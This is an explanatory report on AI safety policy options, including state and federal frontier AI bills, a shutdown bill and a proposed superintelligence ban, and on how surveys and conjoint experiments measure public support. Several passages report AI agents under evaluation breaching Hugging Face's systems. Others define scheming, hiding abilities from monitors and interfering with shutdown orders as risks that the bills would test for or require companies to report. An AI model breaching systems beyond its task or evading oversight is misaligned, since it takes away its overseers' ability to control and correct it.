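# Concrete policy options for AI safety and how the public responds to them

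## What makes a policy proposal concrete, and how is the public's response measured?

AI safety policies are rules meant to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They range from publishing safety test results to banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks. Some campaigners ask for a specific law, while others ask only for safe AI or a slowdown, and the two groups disagree about which approach better wins over the public. Settling this disagreement requires a way to judge how specific a demand is and a way to measure what people do when they hear it.

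One of the dangers is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, reports that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. It also notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

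Another is loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. This definition comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts. The panel studied an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* had judged that current systems could not pose such a risk, but its experts were using a stricter definition, in which there is no clear path to regaining control. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control either, but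 it said that stopping this incident does not ensure that more capable agents could be stopped.

Harms to jobs and children are closer to daily life. The February evidence showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. On children, the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes growing circulation of AI-generated sexual abuse material. It also notes links between chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes and several severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

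### Four levels of detail

The same demand can come in very different amounts of detail. The wording below is invented.

| Level | The demand | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AI should be safe. | What counts as safe, and whose job it is |
| Principle | AI companies must test their models. | Which companies, which tests, when, and what follows a bad result |
| Policy | Independent testers must check every frontier model for dangerous abilities before release, and a company may not release a model that fails. | Which models count as frontier, what counts as failing, and the punishment for releasing one anyway |
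| Bill | A developer that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model must give a federal testing office access 60 days before release. The office tests for help with biological weapons, network intrusion and evasion of human control. Release without its approval carries a fine of up to 5% of yearly revenue. | Where the office sets its pass marks, and how well it enforces them |

A concrete policy proposal specifies who must do what, when, and what happens if they do not. "AI should be safe" is vague because it states a goal without a rule, responsible body or penalty. The policy and the bill are concrete by this definition, but the principle is not, because a company could satisfy it by running a test of its own choosing and filing away the result.

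Each added detail gives supporters something to check, but it also makes the proposal easier to oppose. A company is unlikely to lobby against safe AI as a general goal, but it can lobby against the 60-day period or argue that a computing threshold will miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

A proposal's level of detail is also easy to confuse with its severity. "Ban superintelligence" is a drastic demand that leaves "superintelligence" undefined, while a long bill about publishing safety plans may be precise but require little of anyone. If people in an experiment prefer the bill, they may like its precision or its mildness. To find out which, the experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

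### Harm, policy and action

A campaign message usually contains a harm, a policy demand and a request for the listener to act. Any of these can be concrete while the others are vague. "AI may one day slip out of human control, so phone your senator before Thursday and ask for a yes on the testing bill" combines a remote harm with a specific policy and action. "A chatbot is turning my daughter against her friends, and somebody has to do something" has a vivid harm but no policy and no request the listener could carry out.

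People often cite a study of one kind of concreteness as evidence about another. One example is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages about AI on Americans. The paper uses "concrete" to describe a harm that people can picture in their own lives, such as losing a job. The study varied the harm and the rhetorical tactic and was not designed to compare detailed policies with vague ones, so citing it as evidence that the public wants detailed bills is a misreading.

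In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to compare regulatory proposals. The proposals differed in whether the rules would strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. These are real policy choices, but the proposals did not specify a tester, threshold or fine, so they are closer to principles than to bills on the scale above.

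### Survey questions and margin of error

The simplest way to measure the public's response is to ask whether people support or oppose a proposal. The question is cheap to ask, and pollsters can repeat it for years to track change. But respondents can approve of every proposal at once, and people who have never considered the subject may still answer. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 US adults about AI in April 2023, warned that a survey on such an unfamiliar topic may pick up "pseudo-opinions" instead of meaningful attitudes.

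Even a perfect question leaves sampling error, because a different sample would have given slightly different figures. The margin of error measures this. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, at the customary 95% level, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A poll of 1,000 people with an even split has a margin of sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 200, the margin is about 7 points, so striking claims about groups such as young rural voters often rest on little evidence. Sampling error can easily explain a change of less than about 4.4 points between two polls of 1,000 people each.

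Weighting widens the margin of error further. Pollsters count the answers of under-represented groups more heavily, so a few people may account for a large share of the result. In the survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, weights for British respondents ran from 0.34 to 16.37. By a standard approximation, those 2,029 people provide about as much information as 440 equally weighted ones, which raises the margin from 2.2 points to about 4.7. The American weights were nearly even and barely widened the margin.

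A poll's margin of error does not account for the effects of question wording or careless answers. When Rethink Priorities asked about a pause on some AI research, 51% were in favour, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov polls. The researchers tentatively attributed the gap to their more neutral wording. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question that told respondents to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", whatever their real sources of news, and about 39% failed to do so. Excluding those people made the estimated preferences slightly sharper, which suggests that inattention had added noise to the results but not bias.

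### Forced choices and conjoint experiments

A forced choice makes people give something up by picking between stated alternatives, but it doesn't show whether they would have accepted the alternative they rejected. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore asked people both to choose between proposals and to rate each one from 1 to 7. Even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, probably because they tend to use the top of the scale, a habit that doesn't affect forced choices.

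The study was a conjoint experiment, in which people compare packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent judged nine pairs. Because the features are combined at random, researchers can estimate the effect of each one separately. Randomization also keeps some of the respondents' habits from biasing the estimates. For example, respondents picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time, but every feature appeared first equally often.

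Lundgren and Tallberg report their results mainly as marginal means. The marginal mean for a feature is the share of packages with that feature that respondents chose. In an invented example, 500 people each compare one pair of testing laws. That makes 1,000 laws in all, with each combination of features appearing 250 times.

| | Fine for violations | No fine | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | 155 of 250 chosen | 135 of 250 chosen | 290 of 500 = 0.58 |
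| Company testers | 115 of 250 chosen | 95 of 250 chosen | 210 of 500 = 0.42 |
| Marginal mean | 270 of 500 = 0.54 | 230 of 500 = 0.46 | |

Laws with independent testers won 58% of their comparisons, averaged over the versions with and without a fine. A feature that made no difference would score 50%. The figure measures how often these laws won a comparison, not the share of people who support independent testing, which could be nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

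The average also understates how often laws with independent testers beat laws with the other kind. When both laws in a pair have independent testers, one must win and the other lose, which pulls the average towards 0.50. If half the pairs had matching testers, independent testers won 66% of the comparisons in which the testers differed. In the seven-country study, about 43% of pairs matched on any given feature, so the 12-point advantage that Lundgren and Tallberg found for safety over innovation means that proposals favouring safety won roughly 60% of their comparisons with proposals favouring innovation.

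Most conjoint studies instead report the average marginal component effect, the gap between a feature and a chosen baseline, which here is 16 points for independent over company testers. *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) showed that when studies compare these effects between groups, the result can depend on the baseline. Add government testers as an option, and suppose the marginal means for company, government and independent testers are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 among Democrats, and 0.55, 0.40 and 0.55 among Republicans. Independent testers then seem more popular with Democrats if the baseline is company testers (a gain of 20 points, against none with Republicans), but more popular with Republicans if it is government testers (15 points, against 10 with Democrats). The paper recommends describing group differences with marginal means, here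 0.60 and 0.55 for independent testers, because they don't depend on a baseline.

### Message tests and MaxDiff

In a message test, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages, then compare their answers or actions. A good test includes a control group that sees no message, or an unrelated one, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether even the best message had an effect. The test also needs enough people. With 500 in each group, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and many real persuasive effects are smaller than that.

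Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, ranks messages against each other. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans 15 questions each. Each question showed four messages drawn at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero. The method's main advantage is that it separates messages that would all get a 6 out of 7 on a rating scale.

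The scores are relative, so the top message may persuade no one if the others are also weak, and a message at the bottom might still work well on someone who hears it alone. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only choices on a screen and did not require anyone to sign anything.

### From agreement to a vote

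How much a response tells a campaigner depends a good deal on what it cost the person who gave it. Agreeing with a statement in a survey costs a second. Saying that one would write to a legislator costs no more, and people tend to promise more than they do. A real signature takes a name, usually an email address, and a willingness to go on record, though online it is still cheap. Attending a meeting or a protest takes an evening. A vote comes last because of what the voter gives up. The trip to the polling station is short, but someone who chooses a candidate for their position on AI may have to accept that candidate's position on taxes and abortion. (A referendum on a single AI law would ask for much less.)

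A result at one of these steps is weak evidence about the next. A message could raise agreement by ten points but produce no extra signatures if the people it persuaded were the ones who cared least. It could also double attendance without changing agreement, by telling people who were already convinced when and where to go.

### Salience

Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others. It differs from both support and concern. Asking "Are you worried about AI?" prompts people to think about AI, whereas asking them to rank the country's problems makes them weigh it against war, prices and health care. In the Rethink Priorities poll, half of respondents favoured a pause, but 72% said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life.

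A majority like that can have little influence. In a hypothetical district of 100 voters, 70 favour a testing law and 20 oppose it. One supporter would switch votes over the issue, as would three opponents who work for or invest in AI companies. A legislator who sides with the majority therefore gains one vote and loses three, before counting the effects of donations or lobbyists.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite political science research for the claim that elites and institutions mostly settle the outcome when the public does not rank an issue highly. They infer that campaigners have to make AI a higher public priority before broad support can have much effect, and point to the civil rights, climate and gun rights movements as proof that campaigns can put an issue on the agenda. But those movements are famous partly because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often such campaigns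 fail.

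## Which policies would let frontier AI development continue under rules?

Many AI safety proposals would let companies keep building frontier models if they meet certain conditions, such as publishing a safety plan, submitting to tests, hiring an auditor or keeping a working off switch. Bans, pauses and treaties go further. In the United States, the conditions that already bind developers come mostly from states. The federal versions are still bills, which will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

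### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. These developers must publish a report on each new model when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

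New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows the Californian model but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Most of this information goes to the regulator, not the public. The duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by then. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able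 to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The case for these laws is that a published plan lets outsiders hold a company to its commitments, while incident reports alert governments to failures the company might have kept quiet. The main objection is that the company writes its own plan, so if the law punishes broken promises, a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise little. A House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would partly fix this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the plans. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026.

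### Mandatory testing

Under the state laws, companies largely choose their own tests. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would have the federal government run them. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

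The Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Every developer above the threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over its model's code, training data, design details and weights (the numbers set during training). Testers would try to break the model's safeguards using methods as sophisticated as real attackers' methods, and some of the testing would be classified. They would look for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", in which an AI deceives people by hiding its abilities or subverting their oversight. The developer would get a report on the risks and possible safety measures.

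A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Releasing a model as open source counts as deployment, according to LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, so a company could not avoid the programme by giving its model away.

However, the bill only requires developers to take part in the programme before releasing a model, so they could still release one that received an alarming report. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including ideas for licensing and for monitoring computing hardware. Congress would then decide whether to go further. The programme would also draw up options for extreme cases, up to nationalization, and would close after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

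The main argument for the bill is that Congress would no longer have to rely on companies for evidence about their own products. The Department of Energy runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, so its testers could check for dangerous knowledge that no company is allowed to hold. The main objection is that a department that collected the weights of every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies.

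The size of the fine also matters. For a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion, the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 would be $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. The European maximum would be $300 million, or 3%. Defying S. 2938 for a year would cost at least $365 million, and the bill sets no maximum.

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and has not debated it since. Federal testing remains voluntary. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a House bill from April, would write the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and let it evaluate models, but the standards the center helped develop would be voluntary.

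### Senator Blackburn's larger package

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has included a similar testing programme in a far broader bill, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). One of its 17 titles would create an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" with mandatory participation and penalties. Other titles would make chatbot developers take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, require quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI, and repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

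A section-by-section summary from the Office of Senator Blackburn describes a version of the bill with different numbering. In that version, the Energy Department's programme works much as it does in S. 2938, and developers could not deploy until they had met its requirements. Large frontier developers would also have to publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, and American companies would get first claim on advanced chips before exports to China. The 2026 bill text has no title devoted to either the reporting requirements or the chip priority.

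A broad package can attract senators who care more about copyright or children than about runaway AI. It also gives senators who dislike one title a reason to vote against the testing programme. S. 2938 avoids that problem but has only two cosponsors. The bill number and committee are still blank in Blackburn's text.

### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until a regulator agreed that it was safe enough. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 that an independent oversight body issue licences, but their later bill only asks the Energy Department for recommendations on licensing. The FRONTIER Act includes a registration duty, which is much weaker than licensing because it would not let the government turn a developer down for having a dangerous model. To build or operate a frontier model, large developers would have to pay a fee and file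 a statement of who owns them and whom to contact. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day.

Supporters of licensing compare it with the approval of medicines, where makers must show that a product is safe before selling it. The comparison is weakest on testing, because drug trials measure known outcomes in patients, while AI evaluators have no agreed test that would show a model to be safe in every use people will find for it. A slow process would also favour large companies that can afford to wait. Approval before release would not cover models that companies use only internally.

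No American statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. China requires providers of public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and register before launch, but its reviews focus on the content the chatbots produce.

### Independent audits

The FRONTIER Act would require outside checks on AI developers' safety plans, depending on a company's size over the previous three years. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had followed its plan. One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the plan was adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and would examine models in internal use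 as well as public ones.

The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would fix any problem. The verifier could not block a release, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had opted into the system.

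Under the bill, a model is acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is hard to apply because the result can depend on whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 3%, and no verifier can currently tell those probabilities apart. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, while at 3% the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails.

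Trahan's office argued in *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written about an earlier draft, that private verifiers would be more agile than a federal regulator. The obvious worry is that the developer picks and pays the verifier, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and one that approves models with inadequate safeguards can lose its licence. But the bill shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

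Another weakness is that Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

The FRONTIER Act has been with two House committees since July. States have moved further. Illinois's legislature passed a frontier bill in 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (June 2026) described it as the only one of the three main state measures to require outside audits. The firm expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of verifiers would work.

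### A required means of shutdown

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most direct response to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. It would cover AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices, if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

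These operators would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Covered incidents include an AI interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitor, pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

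After such an incident, the department could order a slowdown or a full shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day in general and $20 million a day for defying an order.

The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast noted in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The revenue rule could also let a new model escape the law during its first months on the market, because it has no revenue from the previous year, unless the department counts it together with older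 versions. The department could partly close both gaps, because the bill requires it to update by rule which companies and systems are covered.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power goes further. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model before any harm occurred, if the Secretary found in writing that catastrophic risk was imminent. The order would also apply to modified copies of the model. Neither bill would make it possible to recall weights that other people had already downloaded.

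*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warned that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who gives the order, what it switches off and when it is justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies who gives the order. On the other two questions, it offers little beyond a list of possible measures and a requirement that the response be "proportionate", which is little guidance for an official deciding whether to turn off a system that hospitals and banks rely on. But a government without such a law may still act in a crisis. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that using powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company, is a serious problem that legislation should fix.

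Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

### Liability

Liability rules make a company pay for harm after its product causes it. Under the version of Blackburn's bill that her office summarised, the US Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties could sue a developer over a defective design, a failure to warn or an unreasonably dangerous product. A business that deployed someone else's AI could be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system.

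Under liability rules, legislators don't need to know in advance which precautions work, because the developer knows its system best and has a financial reason to find out. But liability is a weaker deterrent for the largest harms. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more in a lawsuit over a $1 trillion disaster than in one over a $50 billion disaster. Victims may also struggle to prove which model helped an attacker, or that a different design would have prevented the attack.

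Ordinary negligence and product liability law already applies to AI companies, but courts are still working out how. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide proceed with product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI. Blackburn's bill would create a clearer federal right to sue.

### Whistleblower protection

Enforcing many of these duties depends on someone inside the company noticing that it has broken them. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence employees who work on safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

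Protecting whistleblowers places almost no burden on honest companies, though companies have a legitimate worry about trade secrets. California's protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem might have to rely on general employment law. The American Leadership in AI Act includes a federal ban on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, but Congress has not passed it.

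### Chip export controls

Export controls affect who can build frontier models more than how they build them. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Companies that break the rules risk heavy fines, and wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison.

Chips suit export controls because only a few companies make the best ones, and a government can count them more easily than copies of a program. Supporters hope the controls will keep the United States ahead and give it more time for safety work. Critics reply that the controls cost American firms sales and push China to develop its own chips, while buyers get around them by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. A longer lead improves safety only if companies use the extra time for safety work.

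In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its export policy to consider some sales of powerful chips to China case by case. Some legislators want to limit that discretion. In April a bipartisan group of senators introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which went to the Senate Banking Committee. A House version would let Congress block individual chip sales, as it can with arms sales.

### Preemption

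Preemption would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules, but on its own it puts no duty on developers. Its supporters point to the cost of complying with up to 50 different laws, and Obernolte's office presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent such a patchwork. That argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because the California and New York laws have much in common and the federal drafters borrowed heavily from both.

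In November 2025 Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a month later he issued an executive order to that end (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal state laws, but it can pressure states. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that threats to withhold broadband funding had influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to list the state laws it considered "onerous". The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

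The White House has also given Congress a framework for legislation, which the law firm Latham & Watkins described as a nonbinding blueprint. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

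For example, suppose federal law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. If that is a floor, it replaces California's weaker 15-day limit, but another state may still require a report within 24 hours. If it is a ceiling, it overrides both state laws.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced is closer to a ceiling on state rules. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but still let them protect consumers and minors. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws and replace only weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast had not seen bill text matching the outline by the end of the month. Lieu, who will join the leadership of the new Democratic House in January, accepts preemption in principle but has said he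 would reject a federal ceiling. For now, no federal law preempts the state frontier AI laws.

### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who must act, and when | Enforcer and penalty | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports: SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | California attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force |
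| The same: RAISE Act | Large frontier developers; incidents within 72 hours | New York attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| The same, plus testing: EU AI Act | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission; up to 3% of revenue or €15 million | In force |
| Government testing: S. 2938 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, before release | Department of Energy runs the tests; at least $1 million a day | In Senate committee |
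| Approval before release | Developers, before release | A licensing body | No US statute |
| Audits: FRONTIER Act | Developers above revenue and spending thresholds | Federal and state attorneys general; up to $1 million a day | In House committees |
| Shutdown: Kill Switch Act | Operators with $500 million in revenue from a system that cost over $100 million to train | Homeland Security; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | In House committee |
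| Liability: Blackburn bill | Developers, after harm | Attorneys general and private parties; damages | Not passed; existing law applies |
| Whistleblower protection: SB 53 | Frontier developers, when safety staff report a danger | Employees can sue | In force in California |
| Chip export controls | Chip sellers, before export | Commerce Department; fines and prison | In force; stricter bills pending |
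| Preemption: FRONTIER Act | States, when they regulate frontier developers | Courts set aside state rules | Not passed; floor or ceiling unsettled |

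## Which policies would halt or limit frontier AI development?

Apart from emergency orders, the laws and bills that regulate frontier AI would let a company that complies build a more capable model every year. Other proposals would ban some systems, pause work above a threshold or stop the growth in computing power. Some of these halts would end when a new regulator or law is in place, and others would end only when AI has become safe to build.

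### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) would permanently ban superintelligence, ban any system with certain warning signs, and pause other advanced AI work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had made rules.

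*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ban would define superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The ban on warning signs reaches further. The bill calls them "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the ability to:

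- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

One such trait would be enough to make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even inside a company.

The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

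Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published when they announced the bill on September 3, compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

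The bill gives no date for the end of the pause, and new regulators take time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. At that pace, the AI pause would last about two and a half years. The president could also end it early by rushing out weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

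### Would the ban cover existing models?

The bill's effect depends on which part of it one applies. The September 3 summary defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human ability across most tasks, so if Astra did qualify, the ban as worded in the summary would have covered a product already on sale.

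By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, press accounts described the test as exceeding human ability, which is harder to meet. A court would still have to decide whether to compare a model with the average person or the best specialist, since a model might beat the average person at most tasks but lose to the best specialist at nearly all of them. The court would also have to decide how finely to divide the tasks. If writing and mathematics count as one task each, a model that is superhuman only at mathematics exceeds human ability at one task out of two, but if algebra, geometry and statistics count separately, it does so at three out of four.

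The precursor list is much more likely to cover existing systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, pointed out that the sponsors' own press release said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. The piece also cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the list also covers systems that automate the research, regardless of how much they speed it up.

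The breach of Hugging Face and the companies' own worries about biological weapons also suggest that current models may already have some of the abilities listed in the bill. On a plain reading, companies would have to remove those abilities from models they already run, or delete the models. The sponsors seem to have expected some of this, since they write in their summary that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But Sanders and Casar present the bill as a ban on a future technology plus a temporary pause, and people who support those two measures might be surprised that it could also take current products off the market.

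The vague wording matters more because the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. An engineer who went ahead with training, knowing that a banned trait might well appear, could be reckless even if nobody wanted the trait.

Casar has since suggested a narrower law. In November he posted "Ban RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which, as Reason noted, uses the term once and does not define it. A skinny bill would have to define where ordinary programming help ends and self-improvement begins, which is hard because the same coding assistant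 can fix both a shopping website and an AI training program.

### Supporters and critics of the ban

The sponsors mainly argue that the companies have already accepted the principle of halting development. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" of AI that it could no longer operate safely, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development". Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to set safety limits based on its own tolerance for risk.

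Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Scholz, speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

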